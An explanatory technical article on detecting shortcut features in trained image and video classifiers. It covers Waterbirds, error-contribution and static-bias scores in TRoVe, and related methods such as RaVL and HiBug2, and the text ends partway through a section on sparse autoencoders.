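# Finding shortcut features in trained classifiers by their effect on errors and the model's reliance on them

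## What a shortcut feature is, and why two measurements are needed to find one

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples labeled with the correct class, adjusting its weights until its predictions match the labels. Training doesn't specify how the model should reach those predictions. If an incidental property of the examples correlates with the label, such as the scenery behind an animal or a hospital's mark on an X-ray, the model can score well by using that property alone. Researchers call this a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, including real-world use.

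Some methods search for shortcuts in a model that has already been trained. They need an annotated validation set, which contains examples not used in training. These examples have correct class labels but usually no labels for their incidental properties. From this set, the methods extract candidate features, which are recurring properties of the data such as a background, an object or a phrase. They then rank the candidates by error effect and reliance. A feature's error effect is how much its presence or absence changes the rate or size of the model's errors. Reliance is how much the model's output depends on the feature, whether or not the output is correct.

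### The Waterbirds example

The most common test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset with a shortcut built in. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest.

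Bird type and background together give four groups, where a group is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of the shortcut feature. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. After standard training, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test images. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. The average can be high despite this because rare groups have little effect on it. At the proportions of the training data, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still reach almost 99% accuracy.

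Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the details of training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data instead of 300, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, got a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% from ordinary training on the same benchmark with different settings. So a developer cannot determine how much a misleading correlation harms a given model just from knowing that the dataset contains it.

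### Three conditions

A shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in the training data and is used by the model, but is not part of what the task is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

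Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird itself the spurious one. Steinmann and colleagues count a feature that is irrelevant to the task as spurious whether its correlation with the label is real or an accident of collection. When the task is to recognise birds, a water background has a real correlation, because waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, in nature as well as in the dataset. A photographer's signature that happened to appear only on the waterbird images would be an accident of collection.

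*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three other definitions of a shortcut: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The paper's own definition is comparative. For example, a model might have to classify red or green handwritten digits by whether they are below five. Some pairs of images share a digit class but differ in colour, and others share a colour but differ in digit class. The shortcut bias measures how far the model goes wrong on these pairs by relying on colour, from 0 for a model that always relies on the digit to 1 for one that always relies on colour.

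This definition usefully ties the shortcut to a particular model's behaviour, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that any model with some errors and some correct answers has at least one shortcut relative to the feature that truly defines the classes. A developer with a list of candidates therefore needs a way to identify the serious ones.

### Why a predictive feature may go unused, and a weaker one may not

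Whether a model uses a feature depends on more than how well the feature predicts the label, so searching the training data for irrelevant properties that predict the label is not enough to find shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

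To vary the two separately they generated artificial data. Each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a potential shortcut, and the sign of each number gave the right label at a chosen rate. They embedded both numbers in a 100-dimensional input and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution. After training on 3,200 examples they probed each network at 900 points covering the combinations of the two features. Their reliance score compares how closely the network's answers follow the shortcut with how closely they follow the core feature. From this they subtracted the score of the statistically best classifier for the same data:

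bias = reliance(model) − reliance(optimal classifier)

The subtraction matters because, when the two features are correlated, even the best classifier may use the shortcut to some extent, so only the excess over that classifier's use needs explaining. Networks showed an excess when the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, even though the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut only 85%. The excess was larger in deeper networks and small in purely linear models.

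Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where it agreed with the bird and fell on images where it conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on the conflicting images. None of these changes makes the background less predictive of the label, so a search through the training data would have given it the same score each time, and only a measurement on the model could have detected the difference in how much the model relied on it.

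### Error effect and reliance come apart

A candidate can score high or low on each measurement, which gives four cases. The entries below all concern a classifier trained on Waterbirds, and the two in the bottom row are hypothetical.

| | Errors rise with the feature | Errors do not rise with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | Land background behind a waterbird | Water background, in a validation set where it always agrees with the bird |
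| The model does not use it | Blur | The direction the bird faces |

The best-known example of a shortcut feature is a land background, which the model uses as evidence of a landbird even when the bird is a gull in a forest.

Blur can cause errors without being a shortcut. Suppose the model misclassifies 5% of sharp photographs and 30% of blurred ones, with the same rates in both classes. Blur makes the outline of the bill harder to make out, but the model has not learned to treat blur as evidence for either kind of bird. The developer needs sharper photographs. Trying to reduce the model's reliance on blur would not help, because the model does not rely on it.

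A feature that the model relies on but that causes no errors is more worrying, because the model can score well while depending on it. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. The model scored 99.2% on ordinary test images, although using the animals alone would have given only about 73%. Its accuracy was 0.0% on the worst of the sixteen combinations of agreeing and conflicting cues. If the cues vary independently, all four conflict with the label in about six images per million, so a validation set of ordinary size would probably contain no such image.

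A search based only on errors would list blur alongside the land background without distinguishing between them, and would miss most of what Alavi's model had learned. A search based only on reliance would put bills and feet at the top of the list, because a good bird classifier depends heavily on them, followed by any other cue the model uses, whether or not it has ever caused a mistake. A search therefore needs both measurements. *TRoVe* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires both in its method for models that classify image sequences.

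Combining the two measurements favours shortcuts that already cause errors in the validation set and gives a low rank to those that would cause errors only after conditions change. It also lets through some features that are not shortcuts. For example, if a landbird has a gull-like bill, the model may rely on the bill and misclassify the bird because of it, even though the bill is relevant to the task.

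### What the same data cannot settle

More validation data of the same kind would not remove that last difficulty. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a small example that has a label and two features, shape and colour, each with two values. Half the data come from each of two sources, but nobody has recorded which source each data point came from.

On one account shape is the cause. The label matches the shape 75% of the time in both sources, and the colour then copies the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. On the rival account colour is the cause. The label matches it 85% of the time in both sources, and it is the shape that copies the label, at 80% in one and 70% in the other. Once the sources are pooled, the two accounts give identical frequencies:

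- both features match the label: 63.75%
- only shape matches: 11.25%
- only colour matches: 21.25%
- neither matches: 3.75%

Yet they differ on which feature will still work in a third source. Lin and colleagues prove that, for data generated in this general way, another account always fits the same distribution of inputs and labels but divides the features into stable and unstable ones differently.

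A further test used two datasets of coloured digits. Shape was the stable feature in the first and colour in the second, and the unstable feature matched the label in only 10% of test images. EIIL, a method that uses an ordinarily trained model to estimate the missing division into sources, scored 67.2% on the first dataset and 17.8% on the second. EIIL assumes that ordinary training produces a model that relies on the unstable feature. On the second dataset, the ordinarily trained model relied mostly on colour, so EIIL discarded the feature it should have kept. IRM, a related method that was given the true division into sources, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

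The same limit applies to a search for shortcuts in a trained model. Error effect and reliance are computed from the inputs, the labels and the model's outputs, and the model was itself trained on data of the same kind. The scores would therefore be identical under both accounts. Any method that identifies one feature as the shortcut also uses something beyond the data and the model, even if only an unstated assumption. Lin and colleagues suggest using recorded information, such as the time or place of each example, or human annotations.

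A validation set with a deliberately different mix is also outside information. Sagawa and colleagues split each class of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test images, which they could do only because they composed the images themselves. They warn that an ordinary validation set would be as skewed as the training data. A validation set with the same skew and a quarter the size of the Waterbirds training set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so each misclassified bird would lower that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

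With class labels on the validation data, we can identify wrong predictions and compare images within a class. Comparing within a class is essential for Waterbirds, where a land background lowers accuracy on waterbirds and raises it on landbirds, so its average effect across both classes could be near zero. But class labels don't show which images share a background or whether the classifier should use the background in its predictions.

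That judgement varies more than the term "spurious correlation" suggests. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a review of 287 papers, found four senses of "spurious", often more than one in the same paper. It counted 126 papers that called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to unseen data, 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, 80 because it did harm, and 53 because a human would not use it. A feature can be spurious in one sense but not in another. For a camera that counts birds at one lake, where the waterbirds stay on the water year after year, the background generalises well but is still irrelevant to what a waterbird is. Whoever commissions the classifier has to decide whether relying on the background is acceptable.

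## One complete method, step by step: TRoVe

TRoVe, a method by Varma and colleagues, covers the whole search, from extracting candidate features to ranking them. It was built for vision-language models that classify image sequences. Each model has a vision encoder, which turns a sequence of images into an embedding (a vector of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase such as "a video of a person welding". The model classifies a clip by picking the class name whose embedding is closest to the clip's. A developer can therefore choose the classes by writing down their names, without further training.

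Typical tasks are recognising an action in a video or telling from successive chest X-rays whether a patient's pneumonia is improving. Both should require the model to use change over time, but the model may rely on a static feature instead, meaning anything visible in a single image, such as a background or an object. For example, VideoCLIP-XL, one of the models in the study, often predicts "climbing tree" when trees are in view and the correct label is "swinging on something".

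*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) measured this tendency with clips that show a person performing one action in front of the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Given five labels for each clip, the vision-language model InternVL3-8B chose the person's action 40% of the time and the action that matched the background 49% of the time. A version almost ten times as large chose the person's action more often (46%) but the background's action about as often (48%).

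Some recent models hardly use the order of the frames. In tests for *GenVideoLens* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B performed almost identically whether the frames were in order, shuffled or repeated. These tests covered only the detection of AI-generated video.

To make a background-swap test, someone has to already suspect the background and compose the clips. TRoVe is for a developer who has ordinary validation clips and doesn't know which features to suspect.

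### From clips to candidate features

TRoVe takes a trained model F and an annotated validation set as input. Each clip S in the set is a sequence of n images with a correct class label y. The labels apply to whole clips. Nobody has to mark which frames contain a tree or list trees as a possible shortcut.

The method first splits every clip into its separate images. It repeats each image n times to make a frozen clip, which is as long as the original but has no movement. The model's own vision encoder then turns the frozen clip into an embedding. This encoder is a sensible choice because images that the model represents similarly get similar embeddings. A property that the encoder barely represents is unlikely to form a cluster, but the model is also unlikely to rely on it.

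Spherical K-means then groups the embeddings into k clusters. It assigns each embedding to the cluster centre at the smallest angle from it, moves each centre to the average direction of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. To choose k, TRoVe tries several values and keeps the one with the highest Silhouette score, which compares each embedding's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. Varma and colleagues based the range of values on the number of classes. They tried 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 clusters for Kinetics400, a video dataset with 400 action classes, and every number from 4 to 11 for a chest X-ray task with two classes.

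Each cluster C is one candidate feature. Ideally, its images share a property that a person can recognise and name, such as visible trees. Cluster membership replaces the missing feature labels, so an image in the tree cluster counts as showing trees. A clip counts as containing the feature if at least one of its images is in the cluster.

### The error contribution score

TRoVe measures error effect with the error contribution score (ECS). It computes one for each cluster C and each class y that has at least one clip with an image in C:

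ECS(C, y) = acc(¬C, y) − acc(C, y)

acc(C, y) is the model's accuracy on clips of class y with at least one image in C, and acc(¬C, y) is its accuracy on clips of class y with no images in C. The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0.4 means accuracy is 40 percentage points lower when the feature is present. A score near 0 means the feature makes little difference to accuracy, and a negative score means the model is more accurate on clips with the feature.

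As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the comparison has to be made within a class. Varma and colleagues used an object detector to find clips with trees, and VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy on "swinging on something" was 16.7 points lower on those clips than on clips without trees. Trees would probably help the model on "climbing tree". TRoVe lists a feature under the class whose accuracy it lowers, so the developer has to look at the wrong predictions to see which class the model favours when the feature is present.

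### The static bias score

TRoVe measures reliance with the static bias score (SBS). It uses only clips that the model got wrong. From the images in C, it keeps those that come from misclassified clips of class y, and this set is C_wrong. For each of these clips, ŷ is the wrong label that the model chose. TRoVe then makes a frozen clip from each image I in C_wrong and runs the model on it:

SBS(C, y) = (1 / |C_wrong|) × Σ softmax(F(I, I, …, I))_ŷ

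|C_wrong| is the number of images in the set, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. F produces a raw score for every class, softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the subscript picks out the probability of ŷ. The SBS is therefore the average probability that a single still image gives to the same wrong label as the whole clip. Because neural networks are often overconfident, Varma and colleagues first calibrate the probabilities by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a technique called temperature scaling.

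The SBS runs from 0 to 1. A high value means one still image is enough to reproduce the model's mistake. A low value means the mistake depends on something else, such as movement or the other frames, or that the model had low confidence to begin with. The task requires movement and a frozen clip has none, so a model that relied on movement would have little basis for a confident answer. Confidence on a frozen clip therefore suggests that the model relies on what is in the image.

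The SBS uses only mistakes, so it cannot detect a shortcut that has not caused any. If a model recognised every "climbing tree" clip correctly from the trees alone, C_wrong would be empty for that class, and TRoVe could find the shortcut only through clips of other classes that show trees.

The SBS also lacks a comparison with images that don't show the feature. In the tree example, Varma and colleagues took still images from the misclassified "swinging on something" clips and recorded the model's highest probability for any class. This averaged 42.8% for images with trees, against the 0.25% expected by chance with 400 classes, but the average for images without trees differed by only 3 points. They count the large gap from chance as evidence of a learned bias. The gap shows that the model makes confident predictions from still images in this class, but it is weak evidence that the trees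 are the reason. The wrong label, "climbing tree", is better evidence of that.

### Combining the scores

TRoVe scores each cluster by adding its ECS and SBS, then ranks the clusters from highest to lowest. In their work on existing models, Varma and colleagues also excluded candidates with an ECS below 0.1 and an SBS no higher than chance, which is 1 divided by the number of classes. As worded, this rule removes a candidate only if it meets both conditions.

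The numbers in this example are invented. A model chooses among ten actions, and its validation set includes 200 clips of people dancing. The model misclassifies 36 of them. The frames of these clips fall into four clusters. To keep the arithmetic simple, every clip has eight frames, and each clip's frames all belong to one cluster.

In 40 of the clips, people dance on a basketball court. The model misclassifies 20 of these and 16 of the other 160. Its accuracy is therefore 144/160 = 0.90 without the court and 20/40 = 0.50 with it:

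ECS = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40

For the SBS, TRoVe takes the frames of the 20 misclassified court clips. The model labelled 15 of these clips "playing basketball", and their still frames give that label an average probability of 0.90. It gave the other five clips various labels, to which their still frames give an average probability of 0.30:

SBS = (15 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.30) / 20 = 0.75

The sum is 1.15. The other three clusters contain clips in dim light, clips with a microphone in view, and clips in front of a plain wall. The model often misclassifies dancers in dim light, but it predicts a different wrong label each time and gives that label little probability when shown only a still frame. It rarely misclassifies dancers near a microphone, but when it does, it predicts "singing" and gives that label a probability close to 1 from a still frame alone.

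| Cluster | Wrong with the feature | Wrong without it | ECS | SBS | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball court | 20 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Microphone | 3 of 20 | 33 of 180 | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Dim light | 12 of 20 | 24 of 180 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Plain wall | 1 of 120 | 35 of 80 | −0.43 | 0.05 | −0.38 |

Using both the ECS and the SBS, TRoVe ranks the basketball court first. With only the ECS, it would rank dim light first, although dim light is no more a shortcut than blur is for the Waterbirds classifier. With only the SBS, it would rank the microphone first because of three misclassified clips. Varma and colleagues found that dropping the ECS made the ranking worse on their own benchmark, but they did not test dropping the SBS.

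A candidate can rank highly without a high value on both scores. The microphone comes second with an error effect of about zero because its SBS is high enough to make up for it. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them would put dim light second (0.07) and the microphone below it (−0.03). The cut-offs wouldn't remove the microphone either, because chance is 0.10 with ten classes and only the plain wall fails on both scores.

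The ECS compares clips that contain a feature with all the other clips of the class, so a cluster's score depends partly on which other features are in the validation set. The 80 clips without the wall include those with the court and the dim light. The wall's ECS of −0.43 therefore doesn't mean that a plain wall helps the model.

### When a feature appears in only part of a clip

Suppose instead that each of the 40 court clips shows the court in two of its eight frames and a close-up of the dancer's feet in the other six. The close-ups form a fifth cluster. The court cluster's ECS is still 0.40, because a clip counts toward a cluster if even one of its frames is in it. The feet cluster includes frames from the same 40 clips, so its ECS is also 0.40.

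The SBS can separate them because TRoVe computes it from individual images. If still images of the court again average 0.75 for the wrong label and still images of the feet average 0.10, the sums are 1.15 and 0.50. The set of frames showing a basketball court is then first on the list, so the developer doesn't have to guess what was wrong with 20 different clips.

Averaging all eight frames into one embedding per clip would make this distinction harder to see. The court frames would make up only a quarter of each average, and the result wouldn't show which frames mattered. Varma and colleagues say this is why error-finding methods that treat a clip as a single item did poorly on their benchmark.

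### When clusters merge or split features

TRoVe can only rank the clusters it has, and a high Silhouette score doesn't guarantee that they are useful, because the score is higher for compact, well-separated groups, whatever their members have in common.

In the dancing example, the clustering might merge the 40 court clips with 40 plain-wall clips that the model classified correctly. Accuracy would then be 60/80 = 0.75 on the merged cluster and 104/120 = 0.87 on the remaining clips, so the ECS would fall from 0.40 to 0.12. The SBS would stay at 0.75, because the model made no mistakes on the added clips.

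Splitting a feature across clusters does less damage. If the court clips formed two clusters, each with 20 clips and 10 mistakes, both would have an ECS of 0.36. The court would take up two places in the ranking, and each score would rest on half as many clips.

K-means also puts every image into exactly one cluster. A frame that shows both a baby and a tree might go with the babies, with the trees, or into a cluster of its own, depending on what dominates its embedding. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) had used image regions instead of whole images, but only for models that take single images.

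### How few clips a score may rest on

The ECS requires enough clips of the same class both with and without the feature, so it is undefined for a feature that appears in every clip of the class. The SBS requires enough misclassified clips that contain the feature. In the dancing example, the SBS of the plain wall depends on a single clip.

Even the court's ECS of 0.40, from 40 clips with the feature and 160 without it, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.56. Real classes can be much smaller. Varma and colleagues split the Kinetics400 validation set into one part for finding features and another for testing corrections. In the second part, the five top-ranked features for VideoCLIP-XL matched only 17 clips of the affected classes, an average of 3.4 per feature. If the first part had similar numbers, one extra mistake would lower acc(C, y) by about 30 percentage points, three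 times the ECS cut-off.

The search also scores at least 800 clusters on Kinetics400, each for every class represented in it, and keeps the highest sums. Some of these sums will be high by chance, and neither formula corrects for this. The best safeguard is to recompute the top candidates' scores on clips not used in the search.

### Telling a static feature from the action

The reasoning behind the SBS depends on the task requiring movement, a condition Kinetics400 only partly meets. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) tested C3D, a video network of that period, on Kinetics without giving it any of the clips' movement. For about 35% of the classes, its accuracy was within one percentage point of its accuracy on the full clips. The clips' movement mattered least for playing paintball and most for juggling a ball.

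Researchers have found the same problem in other datasets. For *Only Time Can Tell* (2019), researchers shuffled the frames of videos and selected the classes that became unrecognisable, because many others could still be recognised. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022) reported that one well-chosen frame could be enough for many standard benchmarks, including some questions written to test understanding of time and causes. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2025) found that single frames are still often enough on the most widely used video-language benchmarks. Varma and colleagues ruled the problem out on their own synthetic benchmark by checking that a single-frame model could not solve the task, but there is no such guarantee for Kinetics400.

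This is a problem for the SBS mainly when two labels fit the same clip, because the score only counts confidence in a wrong label. A model that correctly recognises paintball from one frame adds nothing to it. For one model, TRoVe flagged swimming pools as a cause of errors on "somersaulting", where the model often predicted "springboard diving" or "jumping into pool". Varma and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions are not necessarily wrong, and suggest that TRoVe could also help find labelling errors.

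Frozen clips also have the drawback of looking unlike the videos the model saw in training. When Huang and colleagues gave C3D one frame repeated 16 times, its accuracy on Kinetics fell from 47% to 31%. They then trained a generator to add plausible movement to the frame, without using the clip's real movement, and picked the frame on which the network was most confident. With both changes, the gap shrank to 5 points. So about two-thirds of the drop came from the unfamiliar input and the choice of frame, rather than from the missing movement.

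An unfamiliar input could also affect the model's confidence, so a low SBS might result from poor performance on frozen clips even if the model uses the feature. C3D is much older than the models Varma and colleagues examined, so the size of the effect may be different in those models.

Even when a task requires movement, a single frame can contain legitimate evidence, because the model may have to recognise what is moving to know what happened to it. *VITATECS* (2023), which introduces a dataset for testing how well video-language models understand time, describes completely separating temporal from static information as infeasible. Something-Something V2, for example, is a dataset with classes such as "pushing something from left to right". Its designers meant to make single frames useless as a shortcut, but according to *The TIME Machine* (2026), many of its classes need appearance as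 well as movement.

A background can both help and mislead a classifier. When Zhou and colleagues gave a classifier only the person, without the background, its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 23.3% on clips with swapped backgrounds but fell from 49.9% to 23.5% on ordinary clips. A high TRoVe score for a background would therefore be a reason to examine how the model uses it, but not necessarily to remove it.

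Sometimes the static feature is the person performing the action. One cluster that TRoVe found shows children with toy carts. The model ViCLIP-B tends to label these clips "crawling baby" or "crying baby" when the correct label is "pushing cart". Cutting out the background or trimming the clip to the moments of action would not remove the child.

The chest X-ray task is harder still to judge. TRoVe linked errors on the class "improving" to a cluster of images with signs of severe pneumonia, such as opacities in both lungs. A radiologist would look for the same signs, but would compare them between the earlier and later X-rays. The model's mistake appears to be treating severe disease in one image as evidence that the patient is getting worse.

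## Where the candidate features come from

A ranking can contain only the features that an earlier step extracted. TRoVe gets its candidates by clustering embeddings of whole frames, so it can miss a small object whose surroundings dominate the embedding. Other methods cluster parts of images, have a multimodal model tag each image, or look for units inside a neural network that respond to a recognisable property. A few start from caption keywords or from hypotheses that a language model writes.

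### Clusters of image regions

RaVL, which Varma and colleagues published a year before TRoVe, clusters image regions. They designed it for vision-language models fine-tuned on a small specialist dataset. Their example is a set of animal pictures in which butterflies usually appear with flowers. A model trained on these pictures may treat a flower as evidence of a butterfly, and then misclassify butterflies without flowers and other animals with flowers.

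Whole-image embeddings make this shortcut hard to identify. Each embedding also reflects the animal, the leaves and the light, so two photographs of the same kind of flower may be far apart. A method that groups misclassified images might still find the butterflies without flowers, but whoever looks through them has to guess what is missing. Clustering image regions instead can produce a group of the flowers themselves.

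RaVL first splits each validation image into regions. These can be equal segments, such as quadrants, or boxes from a region proposal network, which marks parts of the image likely to contain an object. RaVL embeds each region with the model's own image encoder, then groups the embeddings with K-medoids, a relative of K-means in which each cluster's centre is one of its members. It tries numbers of clusters between two and five times the number of classes and keeps the one with the best Silhouette score.

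The next step removes clusters that are unlikely to explain errors. RaVL compares every region with the class names, as if the region were a whole image. For each misclassified image, it finds the region that best matches the wrong label. The cluster influence score is the share of images in which that region belongs to the cluster:

H(C, y) = (misclassified images of class y whose best-matching region is in C) / (misclassified images of class y with any region in C)

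RaVL computes this only for classes on which the model is less accurate when the feature is present. It keeps each cluster's highest score and drops clusters that score below 0.25. It ranks the rest by the cluster performance gap:

G(C, y) = w × (acc(C, y) − acc(¬C, y)), where w = 2 × min(n_in, n_out) / (n_in + n_out)

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of class-y images with and without the feature. A cluster's final score is the sum of the absolute values of G over all classes.

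Suppose a validation set has 100 butterflies and 100 beetles, with these invented results for the flower cluster:

| Class | Accuracy with flowers | Accuracy without flowers | Difference | w | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 95% of 80 | 55% of 20 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Beetle | 60% of 20 | 90% of 80 | −0.30 | 0.4 | −0.12 |

The model misclassifies eight beetles with flowers. If the flower is the most butterfly-like region in six of these images, the influence score is 0.75, so RaVL keeps the cluster and gives it a final score of 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. TRoVe's error contribution score would count only the harm to beetles, because the flowers help the model classify butterflies. RaVL counts both effects, which suits a shortcut that raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on another.

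The weight w keeps features from ranking high because of large gaps based on only a few images, but it also lowers the rank of rare features. A feature that appears in half of a class gets a weight of 1, and one that appears in 5% of it gets 0.1. The cut-off of 0.25 is also less strict than it looks, because some region always matches the wrong label best. If RaVL splits an image into quadrants and one of them is in the cluster, that quadrant will be the best match a quarter of the time by chance.

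Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on models with known shortcuts. For photographs, they gave it the correct object boxes from the dataset, so these tests don't show how well it works when a region proposal network misses the relevant object. They also gave the rival methods the same regions, so RaVL's lead over them is not evidence that regions work better than whole images.

They then applied RaVL to existing models, using a region proposal network for photographs of scenes. For one version of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model from OpenAI, it found a cluster of shop signs. The model's accuracy on "fast food restaurant" was 48.2 points higher when such a sign was in view. For another model, it found that chairs raised accuracy on "restaurant patio" by 23.3 points. A person might well use chairs to recognise a restaurant patio, so the chairs may not be a shortcut.

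On chest X-rays, RaVL linked metal clips in patients' clothing to a model's predictions of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy on this class was 15.3 points higher when clips were present. However, the disease labels came from another X-ray model rather than a doctor, so the clips might affect the labels as well as the predictions.

### Attribute tags

Someone has to look at a cluster before naming it. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) instead names the properties first and then groups the images. A GPT model proposes attributes, such as "object pose", and a set of tags for each, such as "standing" and "lying down". The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image, including its lighting and sharpness.

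HiBug2 obtains the attributes by prompting the GPT model to describe how pairs of images from the dataset differ, and to name properties that could make similar classes hard to tell apart. It then drafts a list of tags for each attribute, extends the list using some of the validation images, and gives every image one tag per attribute. If an attribute doesn't apply to an image, the tag is "not visible".

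The candidates are slices, which are sets of images that share one tag or a combination of tags. With n attributes and m tags for each, the number of possible slices that use exactly k attributes is:

C(n, k) × mᵏ

With 20 attributes and four tags each, there are 3,040 possible slices with two attributes, 72,960 with three, and about 1.24 million with four. Across all sizes, there are 5²⁰ − 1 slices, or about 95 trillion.

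HiBug2 avoids checking most combinations of tags because adding a tag can never increase the number of images in a slice. It starts with single tags and drops any slice with fewer than 10 images. If only eight images show a white bear sitting down, it doesn't check white bears sitting down indoors. It builds each larger slice by merging two surviving slices that differ in one tag, so "white, sitting" and "white, indoors" give "white, sitting, indoors". Chen and colleagues report that this was about 115 times as fast as checking every combination of three attributes, and 510 times as fast for four.

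The same method doesn't work for accuracy, which may rise or fall when a tag is added, so HiBug2 has to compute accuracy for each remaining slice. It then removes any slice on which the model is more accurate than on a broader slice containing it, because the extra tag doesn't help explain the errors.

The list can still be very long. Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a small image network, on about 4,250 photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They found 1,086 slices defined by three attributes on which accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below overall accuracy. These cannot all be separate problems. When they trained the network further on 20 new images of white teddy bears sitting down, its accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy on overlapping slices rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, but accuracy on the other slices fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.

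Proposing many attributes can turn up a feature that a developer would not have thought to check. BLIP, another vision-language model, tended to label black bears as sloth bears when the picture contained a man-made object, such as a zoo's iron fence. The attribute "is a man-made object present" had looked irrelevant to telling bears apart.

Many of the slices describe difficult images instead of shortcuts. Chen and colleagues compared the worst 10% of slices across models and found an average overlap of 86% among four object detectors, but only 31% among three bear classifiers. They conclude that the detectors mostly fail on images that are hard for any model, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. However, three of the four detectors were trained on the same dataset, which could also explain much of their overlap.

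Tagging errors may matter more than Chen and colleagues suggest. They argue that a few wrong tags won't change a slice's average accuracy, which is true of large slices. But a slice may have only 10 images, and then two wrong tags can move its accuracy by 20 points.

### Units inside a network

Asking a multimodal model for attributes limits the candidates to properties it can describe. Some earlier methods instead took candidates from the units of an image classifier and asked people what the units responded to. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) did this for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using units from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50.

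This was not one of the ordinary classifiers they wanted to test. They chose a network with adversarial training, meaning training on images with small changes designed to mislead it, because people can more easily interpret the units of such a network. The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked the units by importance:

importance of unit j for class i = average activation of j × weight from j to the score for class i

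For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi kept the five units with the highest average importance across the images that the network assigns to that class. For each pair of unit and class, five crowd workers saw the images that activated the unit most strongly, along with heatmaps of the relevant areas and versions of the images altered to activate it even more. The workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they labeled 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious.

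Some earlier work chose units by their link to errors, but Singla and Feizi did not, so their search could also find shortcuts that had not yet caused any errors. TRoVe's static bias score would miss these shortcuts.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were labeled spurious, spread over 357 classes. The labels have to apply to pairs because the same feature can be relevant to one class and not to another. For example, a unit that responds to flowers is legitimate evidence for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

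They also avoided repeating the adversarial training for each new task by keeping the units of the ImageNet network fixed and training only a final layer that combines them into the new classes, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, this was enough to find units that responded to the background. Within each class, the images that activated these units least showed the opposite background, so sorting the images by activation also revealed the rare groups.

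### A dictionary from a sparse autoencoder

A single unit of an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by representing each embedding as a combination of a few units from a much larger set. In *ConceptScope* (2025), Choi and Lim use one to build a dictionary of visual concepts from CLIP.

CLIP divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and represents each patch, and the image as a whole, by 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder turns each of these embeddings z into activations f(z) for 32,768 units, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them. Training on ImageNet minimises:

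loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ × (sum of the activations f(z))

Here ẑ is the rebuilt embedding, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term keeps most units at zero. A unit's activations across the patches show roughly where its concept appears in the image.

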